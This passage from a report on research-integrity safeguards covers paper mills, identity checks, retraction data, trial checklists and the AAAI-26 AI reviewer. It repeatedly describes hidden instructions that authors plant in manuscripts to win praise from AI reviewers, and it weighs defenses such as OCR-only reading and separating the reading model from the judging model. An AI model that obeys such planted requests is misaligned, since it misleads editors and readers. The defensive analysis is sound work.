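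Identity checks work best against invented authors, such as the three on the second bixonimania preprint or the six on the reworded copy of O'Brien's paper. They do little against real people. Paper-mill customers would pass because they use their real names to get the paper on their own record, and so would the authors at well-known universities who hid instructions in their preprints.

Lloyd argues that even small extra costs could make paper mills unprofitable, because they rely on cheap, automated identity creation. This is plausible for invented authors and reviewers but less so for authorship sales. A mill that charges hundreds of dollars for an authorship slot could absorb a few dollars for each check, and its customers could verify their own identities.

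Some trust markers even help people who buy authorship from paper mills. According to ORCID, publishers have added more of these markers than any other kind of organisation. A marker on an article confirms that a journal published it under that person's name, even if the person bought their place on the author list. ORCID also urges publishers to collect identifiers from co-authors as well as the corresponding author. That would at least give investigators a reliable list of names, since mills sell co-author places too.

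The preprint server arXiv no longer treats an institutional address as enough for first-time submitters. Since 21 January 2026, they have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, as the journalist Nicola Jones (2026) reports. This requirement mostly burdens independent researchers and newcomers without contacts. Lloyd warns that careless verification risks "replacing an integrity problem with an exclusion problem", and STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* recommends alternative routes for legitimate researchers who can't use the usual ones.

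### What data, files and retraction notices can prove

When researchers deposit their raw data, other people can recalculate a paper's results and look for records that nobody could have measured. A forger then has to invent a consistent dataset instead of a few averages. But the deposit can't prove that anyone collected the data, and even genuine data can support false findings, as the formulaic papers based on the US health survey show. Researchers also have to prepare the files and protect participants' privacy.

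Many researchers do not share their data, so reviewers need another way to judge whether a study is trustworthy. *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction*, a review that combined individual patients' records, used a checklist to judge trials whose data had not been shared. The review describes its choice of passing score as arbitrary.

A digital signature shows that nobody has altered a file since a particular person or organisation signed it. Software computes a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if even one letter of the file did. The signer combines the hash with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signer approved this version.

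Digital signatures would help settle who inserted hidden text. At NeurIPS, Auer blamed a paper's authors for text that the conference had added. If the authors had signed their upload, anyone with both versions could have seen the difference. A journal could get much of the same benefit by storing a hash of every version it receives, which would also show whether an instruction arrived with a revision. However, a file with a hidden instruction can have a valid signature, and the signature stays valid after a retraction. Publishers would have to pay for the software, and authors to keep their signing keys secure.

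Retraction data are the easiest provenance record for an AI developer to use, because Crossref makes the Retraction Watch database openly available. It listed 61,932 retracted publications when Tang and Cai used it. They found 385 contaminated citations, and a check on the day each review came out would have caught only 32% of them. An AI tool can check again whenever somebody asks a question. In another 224 cases, the journal retracted the paper within 1,000 days of the review's publication, so a check at that point would have flagged 348 citations, or 90%.

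This is a good reason for AI tools to show retraction status beside every source in every answer, which would take developers little effort. However, the 90% figure applies only to papers that journals eventually retracted.

### What AAAI-26 published about its safeguards

Biswas and colleagues describe several safeguards in the AAAI-26 AI reviewer. They kept the exact prompts secret to make them harder to target, saved logs of every stage, and inspected early results from 30% of the papers before running the rest. A second LLM then checked the reviews for problems such as revealed identities, offensive or biased content, and missing parts, and people read the reviews it flagged. This LLM did not receive the papers, so it couldn't tell whether praise in a review matched the work or followed a request in the manuscript.

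The team also tested how well the system finds errors. They had an LLM plant 783 errors in 120 papers accepted at the previous year's conference, with each error in its own copy of a paper. The full system, with its separate stages, found 63.9% of them, while a single request to the LLM found 42.9%. The gain was largest for flaws in a paper's main argument (67% against 35%) and smaller for technical errors (76% against 61%).

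The benchmark counts the errors found but not the false criticisms, so it favours a reviewer that criticises everything. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews as more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. The planted errors were also not designed to influence the reviewer. The test is therefore good evidence that separate stages make an AI reviewer more thorough, but not that they make it harder to manipulate.

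The team also checked 100 reviews for invented references and found one mistake among 1,356 citations, a real paper credited to the wrong venue. This error rate is far lower than that of LLMs that suggest references from memory, probably because the AAAI-26 system could search the web. The system was also told to ignore preprints, which would exclude a document planted on a preprint server but not a paper-mill article in a journal.

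### Limiting what a paper can do to the AI

Software can keep hidden instructions from an AI reviewer by making an image of each page, reading the words by OCR and discarding the text stored in the file. The AAAI-26 system made an OCR copy because the LLM misread equations and tables in the PDF, but it also gave the LLM the PDF. Biswas and colleagues cite OpenAI documentation stating that OpenAI's models process both the text extracted from a PDF and images of its pages, so the LLM could probably read hidden text that a committee member wouldn't see.

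Using only the visible page seems to lose little accuracy, since the OCR copy was the better source for equations. Murray's tests also suggest that OCR can separate visible from hidden text with few errors. The method does not protect against visible instructions, flattering abstracts or invented data.

Telling an LLM to treat the paper as data and not as instructions appears to be a much weaker defense. Tomazini and colleagues' warning had a limited effect, and the strict prompt that Choi and colleagues tried failed.

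A sounder design separates reading the paper from judging it. One model reads the paper and fills in a form with fixed entries, such as the sample size, the comparison group and where the data are. A person or a second model then judges the form without reading the paper's prose. The paper could still cause a wrong entry, but its text could not reach the judge directly, and anyone could check the entry against the paper. One of the more stable systems in the *Beyond Imitation* tests worked in a similar way. The drawback is that a fixed form is poorly suited to recording original ideas.

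Choi and colleagues go further and recommend limiting LLMs to structured tasks such as plagiarism checks and leaving scientific judgement to people. A request for praise would then be nearly useless, because the AI would give no verdict. But reviewers would have to do the work themselves, without the kind of AI criticism that King and Worthington found better than that of human experts.

### Several sources and one accountable person

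AI literature tools have a different problem, because a planted or fake paper can mislead them just by being believed. One remedy is to present a claim as established only if several independent sources support it. Suppose 10% of the papers on a topic are fake. Two papers chosen independently will both be fake 1% of the time. But if a paper mill always supplies a second fake paper to support the first, both will be fake 10% of the time.

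Before a tool treats several sources as independent evidence, it has to check that they have different authors, institutions and data, which it can do only if provenance records exist. For example, two papers based on the same public survey are not independent, even if their authors have never met.

The planted-document experiments give this idea mixed support. Extra evidence helped Korn's systems, but two sets of true records usually failed to protect the agents in *DRNOISE*. The rule would also penalise genuine discoveries, which start with a single paper. Labelling a claim as resting on one study seems better than leaving it out.

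The last safeguard in peer review is a person who makes the decision and answers for it. In the AAAI-26 survey, 46.6% of the committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, which suggests that people and AI notice different things. But the person in charge may not read carefully, as the planted phrases in ICML's reviews showed. Asking for written reasons would make such carelessness easier to notice, but it would take up some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

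### Checklists for people who write reviews

Deciding whether to trust a study that no journal has retracted is a problem for people who write systematic reviews as well as for AI tools. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-developed checklist for clinical trials. It cites a study of 847 systematic reviews that had included retracted trials. Removing these trials changed the size of the effect in 16% of the meta-analyses and its direction in just over 8%.

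INSPECT-SR has up to 21 checks. Three cover notices such as retractions, five cover how the researchers ran the trial, two cover copied text or manipulated figures, and 11 cover the results. Some of the results checks need only arithmetic. If 20 patients each give a whole-number pain score, the total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05. An average of 3.45 or 3.50 is possible, but 3.47 is not.

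Reviewers judge each of the checklist's four areas, then rate the trial, without a pass mark, as having no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people do this independently, that reviewers exclude trials with serious concerns, and that they test whether the conclusions change without the trials that raise some concerns.

The checklist's developers chose the checks through two rounds of an expert survey, with 148 and 134 participants, followed by meetings. Forty people then tried a draft. Assessing one trial took a median of 45 minutes, and 37 of the 40 thought their own judgements reasonable. These results are good evidence that people can use the checklist, but they do not show whether the judgements were right. At that speed, two people who each assessed the same 20 trials would need 30 hours in total.

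Wilkinson and colleagues caution against measuring accuracy by comparing the judgements with retractions, because journals fail to retract many bad trials. The concern is fair, but an accuracy test could instead mix trials whose authors admitted fabrication with trials whose raw data investigators have verified. Wilkinson and colleagues also acknowledge that forgers could use the checklist to produce better fakes, though they expect it to detect and deter many more than it helps produce.

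The most informative test was of a similar checklist, the Research Integrity Assessment. Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, applied it to 206 COVID-19 trials from 23 systematic reviews. Only 57 (28%) passed without concerns. The researchers excluded 59 (29%) over integrity concerns and put 79 (38%) on hold for lack of information. The remaining 11 turned out not to be randomised trials.

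These figures do not measure the rate of fraud. The most common reason for exclusion was that the researchers had not registered the trial in advance, which breaches international standards but is not evidence of fabrication. A forger who registered a fake trial on time would pass that check.

Agreement between the two assessors of each trial was moderate, with a kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and in its simplest form it is:

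kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would make two people agree 40% of the time, a kappa of 0.5 means they agreed 70% of the time. Weibel and colleagues used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement. One assessor in each pair was a beginner, so two experts might agree more often.

The assessments took 21 to 27 minutes a trial, but a senior reviewer then had to reassess many of them, which took much longer. The team sent 165 queries to trial authors and received 35 replies. Keeping only the trials that passed cut the median number of trials in a meta-analysis by 60%. The results rarely changed direction but often became less certain. Review authors therefore spend more time and have less evidence to work with, and some of the excluded trials are probably honest.

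Adoption of INSPECT-SR is at an early stage. Cochrane, which produces many of the most trusted health reviews, announced in *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* (2025) that the tool was awaiting Cochrane's formal endorsement. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis evaluating the effect of exercise* on cancer-related lymphedema, one author applied the checklist, but the team did not use the ratings to decide which trials to include, partly because only one person had made them.

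*The role of reviewers in the era of systematic reviews and meta-analysis* (Begagić, Skenderi and Vranić, 2025) gives peer reviewers of systematic reviews a checklist of 23 questions, including whether the authors checked the included studies for signs of a paper mill and whether the references exist. A "yes" shows that someone checked, but not how thoroughly.

### The measures sorted by evidence

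The table groups the measures by how well evidence supports them. "Tested" means that researchers have collected useful data on a measure, though not always on its resistance to manipulation. "Reasoned" means that the case for a measure rests on argument or indirect evidence.

| Evidence | Measure | What it stops | What it misses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | Repeated retraction lookups | Papers that journals have retracted | Fakes that no journal has retracted | Developers, a little |
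| Tested | Separate review stages | Many errors in the paper | Perhaps manipulation | Conferences |
| Tested | Checklists for trials | Retracted, unregistered and implausible trials | Careful forgeries | Review authors |
| Reasoned | Verified identity | Invented authors | Real authors who fabricate or buy papers | Platforms, universities, newcomers |
| Reasoned | Deposited data | Results that don't match the data | Invented or altered data | Researchers |
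| Reasoned | Signed files | Undetected changes after signing | Anything the signer put in | Publishers, authors |
| Reasoned | Reading only the visible page | Hidden instructions | Visible flattery, false data | Conferences, developers |
| Reasoned | Separating the reader from the judge | Instructions aimed at the verdict | False facts in the paper | Conferences, developers |
| Reasoned | Several independent sources | Single planted documents | Coordinated fakes | Developers, authors of new findings |
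| Reasoned | Accountable human decision | Automatic acceptance of an AI verdict | Careless or corrupt people | Reviewers, editors |
| Shown to fail | Asking the AI to be strict | Little | Hidden requests for praise | Nobody |
| Shown to fail | Relying on an LLM's memory of retractions | A few famous cases | Most retracted papers | Misinformed readers |

A warning about hidden instructions falls between the groups, because it works only some of the time.

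Resistance to manipulation is the largest gap in the tested group, and it would be fairly easy to fill. Biswas and colleagues designed their benchmark so that others can repeat it with different papers and changes. A conference could keep the same procedure, replace the planted errors with hidden instructions or inflated abstracts, and measure how much its AI reviewer's comments change before any author's paper depends on them.
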